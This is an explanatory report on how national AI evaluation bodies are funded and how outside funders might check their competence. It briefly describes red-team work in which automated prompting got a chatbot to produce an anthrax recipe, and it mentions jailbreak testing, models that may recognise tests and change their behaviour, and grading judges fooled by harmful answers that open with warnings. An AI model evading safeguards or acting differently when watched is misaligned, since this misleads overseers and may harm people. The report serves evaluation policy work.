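# Funding and Supporting National AI Evaluation Bodies from Outside

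## What national AI evaluation bodies do and who pays for them

A national AI evaluation body is a public institution that tests artificial intelligence systems for capabilities, risks or failures and reports the results. Most are only a few years old. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced what is now the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The governments of Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States have formed similar institutions. These bodies work mainly on AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots. Most cannot order companies to do anything. They ask for access to the models, then publish their results or pass them on.

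The work takes money, specialist staff, testing tools, computing power and the cooperation of the companies that build the models. Many governments are short of several of these, and outsiders can supply some of them. A funder here may be a foreign state, a foundation, a company or an international organisation, and may give no cash at all. Deciding whether to help a particular body is hard because the body may not be competent, its government may misuse the findings or the skills, and the public may not believe test results paid for by an outsider with a stake in them. Aid ministries and international agencies have faced much the same difficulties with regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, so funders can draw on that experience.

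### One test from start to finish

A New York Times feature, which The Indian Express republished in 2026, follows four of the UK institute's specialists as they try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They belong to a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points before someone hostile does.

The institute first needs model access, which is permission to query a model or examine its internal workings on terms the developer sets. In Britain developers grant it voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for testing. Even so, developers do not tell the institute how they trained their leading models.

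Then someone has to write the task. For a test like the anthrax one, that means writing a request that a safe model should refuse and agreeing on what a dangerous answer would contain. This measures the developer's safeguards on the model. The institute also sets tasks that measure ability, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Readers of test results need to distinguish the two kinds of task, because a model may be able to do something that it refuses to do for an ordinary user.

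The team first asked the chatbot directly, in various wordings, and it declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The time this takes is also a finding. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, and a developer can compare that figure with the one for its next version.

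To score the recipe, someone who knows the biology has to judge whether it would work, because a fluent but useless answer is much less worrying. The network attack is easier to score, since evaluators can count the steps the model completes and compare its time with the human's. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in real settings. The UK institute also studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. If they do, a good score would be poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

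The institute sends its results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. It also publishes some of them. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Much of the rest goes only to certain government agencies and companies. This is justified in the anthrax case, where a full account of the method would serve as a manual, but it means outsiders can inspect only part of the institute's work to judge its quality.

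### Who can compel and who can only ask

Nothing in British law obliged the chatbot's developer to act on that result. The institute is a testing body, not a regulator, which could demand information, order changes and impose fines. A few institutions both test and regulate. In 2024 the think tank Centre for Future Generations examined six institutions in detail in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, and only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

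The AI Office had legal powers but was slow to hire for AI safety. More than three months after its launch in May 2024, its AI safety unit still had no head. Within 81 days of its start, the British institute, which had no legal powers, had published a progress report and recruited prominent researchers. CFG also suspects that a body which enforces rules may find it harder to win companies' trust. Some developers told the think tank that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. CFG calls this evidence anecdotal, but if it is right, a body without legal powers gets access partly by doing good work, and outside money will help only as far as it improves that work.

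The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It also works by voluntary agreement. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Being written into law would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not in itself let it compel cooperation.

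### Budgets and staff

The UK institute has the clearest accounts. Its parent science ministry allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). That is a modest cut in cash and a larger one after inflation. In October 2026 the finance ministry promised an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and the Budget repeated the sum, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury did not specify a period in its announcement. The extra money would raise the yearly budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two.

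The institute has roughly 100 employees, who earn at most £145,000 each, apart from senior leaders. If all hundred earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, under a quarter of the £60 million yearly allocation. Pensions and taxes would add to that, but much of the budget must still go on other things, probably computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers. DSIT's plans do not break the figure down, but a team of a hundred testers probably costs less than £60 million a year. AI companies have also paid into the institute's research fund.

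For fiscal year 2026, the US Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI and, in its AI instructions, "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI, according to the text reproduced by Federal Budget IQ. In April 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups, universities and companies led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Congress for more. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) then proposed up to $15 million for 2027, but NIST would also have to fund a grant programme on AI chip security from that sum, so the money for testing might rise by much less than half. The same proposal would cut NIST's overall budget by $547 million.

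CAISI's funding for 2027 is not settled. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and a stopgap runs to 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The stopgap holds the military accounts covered in that article largely at their 2026 levels. If it treats CAISI the same way, the ceiling is still $10 million, which is also the yearly figure the Associated Press gave in November.

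| Body | Sum | Date or period | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | Annual allocation (DSIT); about 100 staff in 2026 (The Indian Express) |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned, £240m in all (DSIT) |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120m | Announced October 2026 | Additional sum, no period given (HM Treasury) |
| US CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Annual ceiling (Federal Budget IQ) |
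| US CAISI | Up to $15m | Fiscal 2027 | Proposal, not law; includes research grants on chip security (House Appropriations Committee) |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | 2024 | One-off set-up money for a body that is also a regulator (CFG) |
| Canada | C$50m | 2024 to 2029 | Five-year total, about C$10m a year (CFG) |
| Singapore | S$50m | 2022 | One-off set-up grant to the Digital Trust Centre, which later took on the institute's role (CFG) |
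| Japan, France | Unclear | 2024 | CFG could not establish a budget |
| India, Kenya | None known | | |

The funding figures for these bodies are hard to compare. The Associated Press put the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one's, which matches $10 million against £60 million a year at current exchange rates. The New York Times compared about $10 million for the American institute with £360 million of government backing for the British one, a ratio of nearly fifty to one, but the British figure covers an unstated period and is far above any single year's allocation. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Singapore's 2022 grant is left.

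### The international network

Governments agreed in Seoul in 2024 to link their institutes, and the network launched that November. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not members in their own right. China and India have institutes but do not belong to the network.

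The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then, the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names.

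Members of the network exchange methods, try to agree on good practice, and have run joint tests. The announcement mentions no common budget, so a poorly funded member still has to find money for salaries elsewhere.

### Five kinds of outside support

Outside help for an evaluation body comes in five forms:

- Money pays for salaries, premises or a particular piece of testing.
- Staff come on loan from another institution, or train the body's own people.
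- Tools are test software, question sets and written methods that the body can use again.
- Computing is processors, or paid time on them, for running models and automated attacks.
- Model access is permission from a developer to query a model or look inside it.

Some gifts fall into more than one category. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits, meaning prepaid use of their models, to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory is not an evaluation body, but a company could support one in the same way. These credits provide both access and computing, but the recipient can spend them only on the giver's products. Their face value is also a poor guide to what they cost the giver.

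A foundation or an aid ministry can provide the first four kinds of support if it has the funds, but developers control the last. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit the access of the independent firms they invite to vet them, or drop those firms. A public body with no legal powers has little more leverage, and developers may not answer letters from a government whose country is a small market.

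### Bodies that pay for themselves, and places that depend on outsiders

Britain has a budget line to 2030 and Canada a five-year allocation, so both can hire. In much of the world, testing happens when a funder from outside the country pays for it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a working draft from the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, is the fullest account of this. It covers a ten-year period and reports fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Foreign or international bodies supported several of the evaluations that do exist. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of a Brazilian hospital system that predicts which patients will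 deteriorate, and Germany's development agency GIZ was the partner in thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

This count covers audits of deployed systems, such as a program that scores children for welfare risk, rather than tests of the newest models, so it measures the weakness of national evaluation bodies only indirectly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the network's institutes (eleven by their count, ten by the British government's) focus on dangers from the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. Richer countries have other checks on AI besides the institutes. This matters to funders because a country without such checks, and without an AI developer of its own, might get more from a body that can audit its welfare and hospital software than from a small copy of the British institute.

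They also give the institutes' average budget as $10 million, with staffs of a few dozen. This cannot be the true average if it includes Britain's roughly $80 million a year, because the other institutes would then have almost no money, but it may be a fair estimate of a typical institute's budget.

Eticas's main claim is that the gap in evaluation capacity is fundamentally a funding problem, and that capacity appears where someone requires evaluation and pays for it. Some of the evidence fits. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but allots less than 0.5% of it, or at most about $21 million, to oversight and governance. A government spending this much could afford an evaluation body but has put its money elsewhere. Eticas itself carries out the kind of audit it wants funders to make compulsory.

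Other evidence suggests that evaluation bodies need more than money. The United States has ample money to fund one, but by November 2026 its evaluation body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then OpenAI, whose models are among those such a body would test, had asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

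Galdon Clavell and Magaard's cases support this. Amnesty International, a well-resourced organisation, tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about people. It could not get access, and published its method and human rights findings instead. Eticas completed an audit of a national child-welfare system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children, and found that the system in practice detected poverty. It delivered the report in March 2020, but the full report is still unpublished, and in 2026 Eticas described the findings without naming the country.

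## Why funders hold back

No funder appears to have said publicly that it turned down an evaluation body because it could not verify the body's work. Such refusals may still happen, because foundations and ministries announce their grants but seldom explain their refusals. Researchers therefore have to infer why funders hold back by looking at their rules and where their money goes.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grant-maker, set detailed rules in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It wanted applicants with a track record and set a higher standard for unrestricted money than for a defined project. It discouraged proposals to found organisations with broad aims and warned that groups without charitable status in American law would need extra checks. It preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and to consider renewal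 once it had evidence of success. A young government institute seeking money for general running costs would struggle under most of these rules, although none of them mentions such institutes.

Other funders also pay for projects rather than institutions. The British AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* gives experts anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The U.S. Department of State's *Responsible Approaches to AI*, an undated call, offered up to $3 million to a single organisation, which would choose the beneficiaries together with the department. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for about $10 million in grants with an October 2026 deadline, comes closest to supporting national evaluation bodies. The foundation thinks that countries other than the United States and China could serve as independent evaluators. But it invited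 researchers, writers, builders and conveners to apply, and the countries it had in mind were mostly rich ones such as Germany, Japan and Canada.

This pattern doesn't show that funders distrust evaluation bodies. They may never have received an application from one, and a ministry may find it awkward to accept a foreign grant. The pattern is also consistent with several different worries, and a funder may have one without the others.

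### The funder cannot see the quality of the work

Funders of AI testing can struggle to judge the work they pay for, because a careless report can look much like a careful one. The problem is worst when testers find nothing wrong. The British team got its anthrax recipe only after thousands of automated requests. A weaker team might have stopped at the chatbot's first refusals and reported that the model was safe, and a funder reading that report would have had no way to know the testing was inadequate.

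Economists distinguish two problems, hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is what the body knows before the grant but the funder does not, such as whether its staff can write a good test or whether a minister edits its reports. Hidden action is what the body does after the grant that the funder cannot see, such as skipping the slow part of a test or moving its best people to other work.

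Hidden information can weaken the pool of applicants. A competent body with a secure budget at home needs a foreign grant less and has less patience with the paperwork, so weak bodies may make up more of the applicants. A funder who suspects this will rate every applicant lower, and some of the good ones will then stop applying. Hidden action is a problem even when the funder has chosen well, because a body that was sound in the first year may not be in the third.

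Grant-makers face both problems in every field, though, and can cope by checking a body before they pay or by keeping some of the money back. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* allows for paying longer or larger grants in instalments, and Coefficient Giving's small first grants have a similar effect. So poor visibility is a reason to check rather than to refuse, provided that the checks work and cost little compared with the grant. No one seems to have measured how well they work on AI evaluation bodies.

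### A bad body can lend false assurance

In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS compared the new institutes with the American agency that crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars, which carmakers use in their advertising. CSIS suggested that AI companies could likewise tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests, which would reward safer products. But if the institute is incompetent, the same advertising misleads customers.

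A wrong result does this kind of harm only if someone relies on it and would otherwise have been more careful. A hospital that would have bought the software anyway loses little from a worthless certificate. This is the usual case in much of the world, where independent audits are so rare that officials buy systems without them. A false pass does much more harm when a regulator or cautious buyer would otherwise have waited for evidence.

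The funder's own reputation adds to the problem. Few people will rely on an obscure body's findings until a respected foundation or foreign government puts its name to them, and then the body has more standing than its skill has earned. A funder can still make the grant and reduce this risk by keeping its name off the reports. It can also ask the body to publish what it tested and found instead of declaring a system safe, though companies may still shorten the findings to "passed".

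### Support may aid abuse

The skills used for testing can also be used for attacks. A government could direct people who know how to find flaws in a network to attack a neighbour's network, or a newspaper's. In a funding notice, the U.S. Department of State cited research showing that AI models built to find new medicines can also identify chemicals about as potent as nerve agents. Test results can be misused too. A security service could use them to choose the most accurate face-recognition product.

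The risk of misuse counts against a grant if the government is likely to misuse the body and the grant affects what the body can do. Often the grant makes little difference. Anyone can already download Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, so withholding it protects nobody. Trained staff, unpublished attack methods and model access are harder to get elsewhere. A funder could leave all of these out and still help a body audit welfare software, although some of the skills staff gained would carry over to harmful uses. Whether a funder who makes no practical difference still shares the blame is a moral and legal question.

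### Outside money may taint the findings

A finding is useful only if people believe it, and they have reason to doubt one that an interested party paid for. The British institute already takes money from OpenAI, whose models it tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the roughly £27 million in the institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. A foundation or foreign state with no models to sell has less of a stake, but its money may let critics at home dismiss a national body as foreign-run.

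Every funder has interests. A home government that hopes to attract AI investment also likes reassuring results, and the American body stopped publishing its research while it was publicly funded. A second, independent source of income might make a body harder to pressure.

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers, on 60 projects in its first round, to work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. It does not pay the people who test OpenAI's models, so the company is not directly funding tests of its own products, although the institute still has some reason to keep a generous sponsor happy.

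### Every state would rather that others paid

When the UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model, every other government could read them for free. Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for the next. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the term to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which testers compare models. In its account, the maker of a benchmark pays for the experts, validation and infrastructure, while regulators, researchers, companies and the public share the benefit. In the paper's formal model, the maker captures only part of the value, represented by a parameter α below one, and so invests less than would be best for everyone. The expense also recurs, because as models improve the old tasks stop distinguishing between them and someone has to pay for new ones.

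Suppose a test costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of ten countries. It would be worth $3 million in total, but any country that paid for it alone would lose $700,000, so each waits for another to act. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this free riding affects spending on AI safety in general, since each actor gains from the others' investment and prefers that they bear the cost. A state considering support for a foreign evaluation body has even more reason to wait, because the benefits of the tests would go largely to others and another rich state might pay instead.

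Free riding is a better explanation for states spending too little than for states spending nothing. Britain pays for its own institute even though anyone can read what it publishes, presumably because the benefits to Britain alone justify the expense. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes that some actors should pay for shared safety work even if others take advantage, but it bases this advice on exercises in which players act out an AI race, rather than on how states have behaved.

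Governments can also make contributions compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes public grants as essential to safety research for much the same reason, but adds that requiring AI companies to insure themselves through an insurer they jointly owned would in effect make them pay for shared research. A government can impose this on companies under its own law, but not on another government.

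Much of an evaluation body's work does not benefit other countries. Some results stay confidential, and an audit of one country's welfare software is of little use elsewhere. A treasury that considers only its own citizens' gains has no reason to pay for such an audit abroad. An aid ministry could still fund it, because its purpose is to benefit the other country.

### Support looks like influence

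CSIS recommended the institute network partly because it could extend American leadership, and noted that the practices the network shaped would mostly affect American companies. Some other American funding has similar aims. A call listed in fundsforNGOs' *CFPs* (2026) offered between $1 million and $50 million of "artificial intelligence assistance" for a platform that would trace the origin of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure to make supply chains more secure. A government that receives such help may reasonably ask whose interests the help serves.

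Geopolitical rivalry may also make funders hold back. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, argues that export controls and technology blockades make countries less able and less willing to take part in AI governance. The report also endorses China's proposals, so it is itself an example of the rivalry.

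A funder may stay away to avoid dragging a small technical institute into this quarrel, or because what it shares could help a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that software for studying AI safety may also speed up work on more capable systems. A state may also worry about falling behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a possible trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, which is sharper when a government thinks other countries are not adopting such measures.

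*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, holds that some safety advances give little competitive edge, so competitors can share them, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. The comparison suits methods for checking that a medical chatbot gives correct doses much better than it suits methods for drawing dangerous knowledge out of a model. Rivalry also gives states a motive to fund foreign institutes, since each would like those institutes to adopt its own methods. Rivalry probably affects which bodies get help more than whether any do.

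### Home budgets come first

Finance ministers answer to domestic voters, and AI testing is short of money even in some rich countries. The American body's funding is capped at $10 million a year, so a $2 million grant to a foreign body would equal a fifth of that and be hard to defend in Congress. Climate aid offers an example of funders holding back. At the COP31 summit in November 2026, six rich states, including Britain and the United States, made no new pledges to the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate damage. New pledges totaled $50.2 million against an annual target of at least $300 million, according to EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31* (2026), which cites the Anadolu news agency.

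Governments that might receive help are under even more pressure. High public debt leaves many developing countries little room for expensive AI policies, as the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) explains. IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026), a record of a discussion about why governments in poorer countries invest too little in digital technology, also mentions debt and competing priorities. A funder can therefore expect that the host government will not take over the salaries when the grant ends. Most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build, according to a white paper from the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, summarised in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026).

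International money has been slow to fill the gap. eTrade for all's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* reports that the UN Secretary-General made the request at a summit in New Delhi. In July 2026 he had not yet presented his recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund would support skills, data and computing in general, and testing would be at most a small part. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), he had already noted that several governments and coalitions had announced AI funds without identifying where the money would come from, and that existing UN funds do not always pay national governments directly.

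The largest foundations can hardly blame tight budgets for holding back. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) calculates that three new AI-linked funds would give away about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5 per cent of their assets, though that rate is assumed, not pledged. One-thousandth of that amount would be $17 million, more than the American body's yearly ceiling. Foundations do have competing priorities. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, gives an example of help for emerging economies that concerns jobs AI may disrupt, not testing. The sums are also small for a treasury, since $2 million is about a fortieth of Britain's yearly spending on its own institute.

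### A funding decision in figures

Most of these worries can be reduced to a chance that the grant does good and a chance that it does harm. A calculation with invented figures shows when holding back makes sense.

A funder is considering a grant of $2 million. It puts the probability that the body is sound at 0.6, where "sound" means competent and unlikely to lend itself to misuse. A sound body's work would be worth $5 million. An unsound one would do $6 million of harm through false assurance or abuse. The grant costs $2 million in either case, so the average result of funding blind, in millions of dollars, is

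0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 − 2 = −1.4

The funder loses $1.4 million on average, even though the body is more likely sound than not. The funder would have to be about 73 per cent sure that the body is sound for blind funding to break even.

Now suppose the funder can buy a check for $0.2 million. The check rejects 80 per cent of unsound bodies and 10 per cent of sound ones, and the funder funds the body only if it passes.

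| What happens | Probability | Result if it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound body passes | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 5 − 2 = +$3m | +$1.62m |
| Sound body fails the check | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsound body passes | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | −6 − 2 = −$8m | −$0.64m |
| Unsound body fails the check | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to $0.98 million. After paying $0.2 million for the check, the funder gains $0.78 million on average, which is $2.18 million better than funding without the check. A body that passes the check is 87 per cent likely to be sound (0.54 out of 0.62).

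The result depends heavily on the share of unsound bodies that the check catches. If that share is d and everything else stays the same, the average gain in millions of dollars is 3.2d − 1.78, which reaches zero at about 56 per cent. Below that, the funder does better to keep its money. A check that caught 40 per cent would still be better than funding without a check, but it would lose $0.5 million on average. On these figures, a funder that believes it can catch only about half of the unsound bodies is right to refuse. A funder that has never tried to find out how many it can catch doesn't know whether refusing is right.

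### What is missing from the sum

Funders who hold back assume that doing nothing does no harm. But a country without an evaluation body relies on tests that other countries designed for their own purposes, and these can miss a great deal. Leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6 per cent in English but above 60 per cent in Yoruba, a West African language, according to a Gates Foundation report cited by Khaleej Times. A body that tested only in English would pass a system that fails most Yoruba speakers. In the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of a UN meeting observed that gaps in technical and institutional capacity affect which countries can govern AI at all. The United Nations also expects that a basic national capacity would help legislators and regulators write workable rules and take part in negotiations on standards.

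If the funder left such losses out when it valued a sound body at $5 million, the true value is higher. At about $7.3 million, funding without the check breaks even, and the average gain with the check rises to about $2 million. The check remains worthwhile until a sound body is worth about $41 million. Above that, wrongly rejecting sound bodies costs more than stopping unsound ones saves.

Support may also improve the body, but the calculation assumes that an unsound body stays unsound. If the grant turned nearly a third of unsound bodies into sound ones, blind funding would break even at the original values. Such improvement is much more likely when the problem is incompetence, which training can cure, than when a government wants to misuse the results.

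The $5 million is the value to everyone. If a state counts only the share that reaches its own citizens, say 40 per cent, then even a body it knows to be sound is worth only $2 million to it, which only just covers the grant. This is free riding again, and checking the body cannot fix it, because the state already knows the body is sound.

The harm might also be far larger than $6 million. With the 80 per cent check, the average gain disappears once an unsound body does about $15.8 million of harm. A leaked method for making a weapon could do far more harm, so a grant that involves such methods needs a much better check than one for auditing welfare software. The people who would suffer from abuse are also rarely the people who would benefit from good testing. A funder who adds up the gains and harms assumes that a gain to hospital patients can make up for an injury to a dissident, and many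 people would reject that assumption whatever the total.

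## How to check a body's competence before funding it

In the invented example above, a check had to catch more than about 56 per cent of unsound bodies to be worth its price. Whether a real check can do that depends on what the funder examines. Competence covers four questions: whether the body can run sound tests, whether it can repeat them, whether it can publish results that someone powerful dislikes, and whether it uses its staff and tools only as it says. A body can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a skilled team may depend on borrowed computing that runs out in December, while a team with its own machines may need a minister's signature before it publishes.

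| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What secrecy hides |
|---|---|---|
| Can it run sound tests? | Published methods, known-answer tests, interviews with the people who did the work | Tests on weapons and hacking, because the body cannot show the tasks or the answers |
| Can it repeat them? | A re-run of a past test, stored logs, proof of its own computing and model access | Little for ordinary tests, but only a partner with security clearance could re-run a secret one |
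| Can it publish unwelcome results? | Founding law, contracts with developers, past reports | Reports that someone stopped |
| Does it use the capacity only as stated? | Computing bills, staff lists, names of those who receive its reports | Nearly all of it, since a funder cannot see work done elsewhere |

### Reading the published methods

Documents cost little to check, so a funder can start there. The international network of government institutes finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* deals with tests that software grades, often by using a second AI model as the judge. A body that follows it should be able to show a funder:

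- why it ran the test and exactly what it meant to measure;
- the model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all the settings;
- full logs of the model's answers and of the grading, as well as the average score;
- separate sets of questions for refining the prompts and for the reported score;
- several attempts at each question, with a margin of error;
- a comparison of the automatic grades with human grades on a sample.

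The separate sets matter because a tester who rewords prompts until the score rises, then reports the score on the same questions, overstates what the model can do. The Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests refining prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

Above all, a funder should insist on seeing the body's logs. A body can write a good description of its methods the week before the funder visits, but thousands of logged answers are hard to fake, and the funder can read a random sample of twenty.

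The checklist leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, so it does not cover the anthrax test or the 32-step network attack. The Network also does not say which items an evaluator with little money should put first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a suggestion from France's institute, which is to identify the decision the test will inform, begin with light testing, and state the limits. A funder should not fail a small body for skipping items if its staff can explain why.

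### Running a past test again

Suppose a body reports that a model completed a hacking task in 60 of 100 runs. The funder pays a second team to repeat the test, and that team gets 45 successes in 100. Models answer with some randomness, so two honest counts will rarely match. The standard error measures how much a gap like this typically varies by chance. Across both sets the success rate is 105 out of 200, or 0.525, so the standard error of the gap is

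√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

The gap is 0.15, or about 2.1 standard errors. If the two teams were measuring the same success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. This calculation assumes the runs are independent. If each team ran ten tasks ten times, and the two teams chose different tasks, the results would vary more and the gap would be less surprising.

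A gap this large justifies asking the body about it but is weak grounds for refusing a grant, because a funder who re-ran ten tests from an honest body would have about a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one such gap.

A single re-run can be far more likely to miss a real fault than to raise a false alarm. Suppose the body's methods inflate its success rates by ten percentage points, from a true 50 to 60. If the body and the funder each did 100 runs, the gap between their results would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only about three times in ten. With 400 runs each, the chance rises to about 81 per cent. If the body did only 100 runs, even an unlimited number of runs by the funder would detect the inflation only about half the time, because the noise in the body's figure remains. A past test with many runs is therefore a better choice for the check.

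### Why honest bodies differ

The government institutes have faced this problem too. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. They chose an open model, which anyone can download, and easy benchmarks because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise.

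On a set of school arithmetic problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, about five points below the British score and more than six below the American. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and to limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, against 96.4 for the Americans and 94.8 for the British. The American and British scores had margins of 0.5 and 0.6, so they were still at least two standard errors apart after the corrections, much like those of the invented teams above.

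On a reading test the gaps were larger. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. The American and British standard errors were under half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. A standard error measures variation from sampling, so a funder cannot use it to judge the effect of differences in method.

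Other causes lie outside the body's control. A company may update a model without changing its name, or serve a cheaper, compressed version of it. Testers may ask for more or less reasoning effort. Answers can vary even with randomness set to zero, because of how the provider batches requests. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, nobody can repeat the test, so a funder may have to use an open model for this step.

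When the scores differ, the funder should ask for the logs and work through them with the body's staff. Singapore's willingness to do this in 2024 is better evidence of competence than a score that happened to match.

### Errors that a re-run repeats

If the second team uses the body's own code, it will repeat the body's mistakes. Two later joint exercises measured errors in automatic grading, which most bodies will need because humans cannot read every answer.

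Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the first of these, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The institutes gave two open models harmful and innocent requests in ten languages, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and Japan and Australia ran independent tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Speakers of each language and a third model then judged the answers.

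The speakers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English and weakest against jailbreaking. The automatic judge's ratings differed from the humans' on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Its most common mistake was to rate an answer acceptable when it opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. The institutes based these figures on one run per language and, for most languages, few reviewers.

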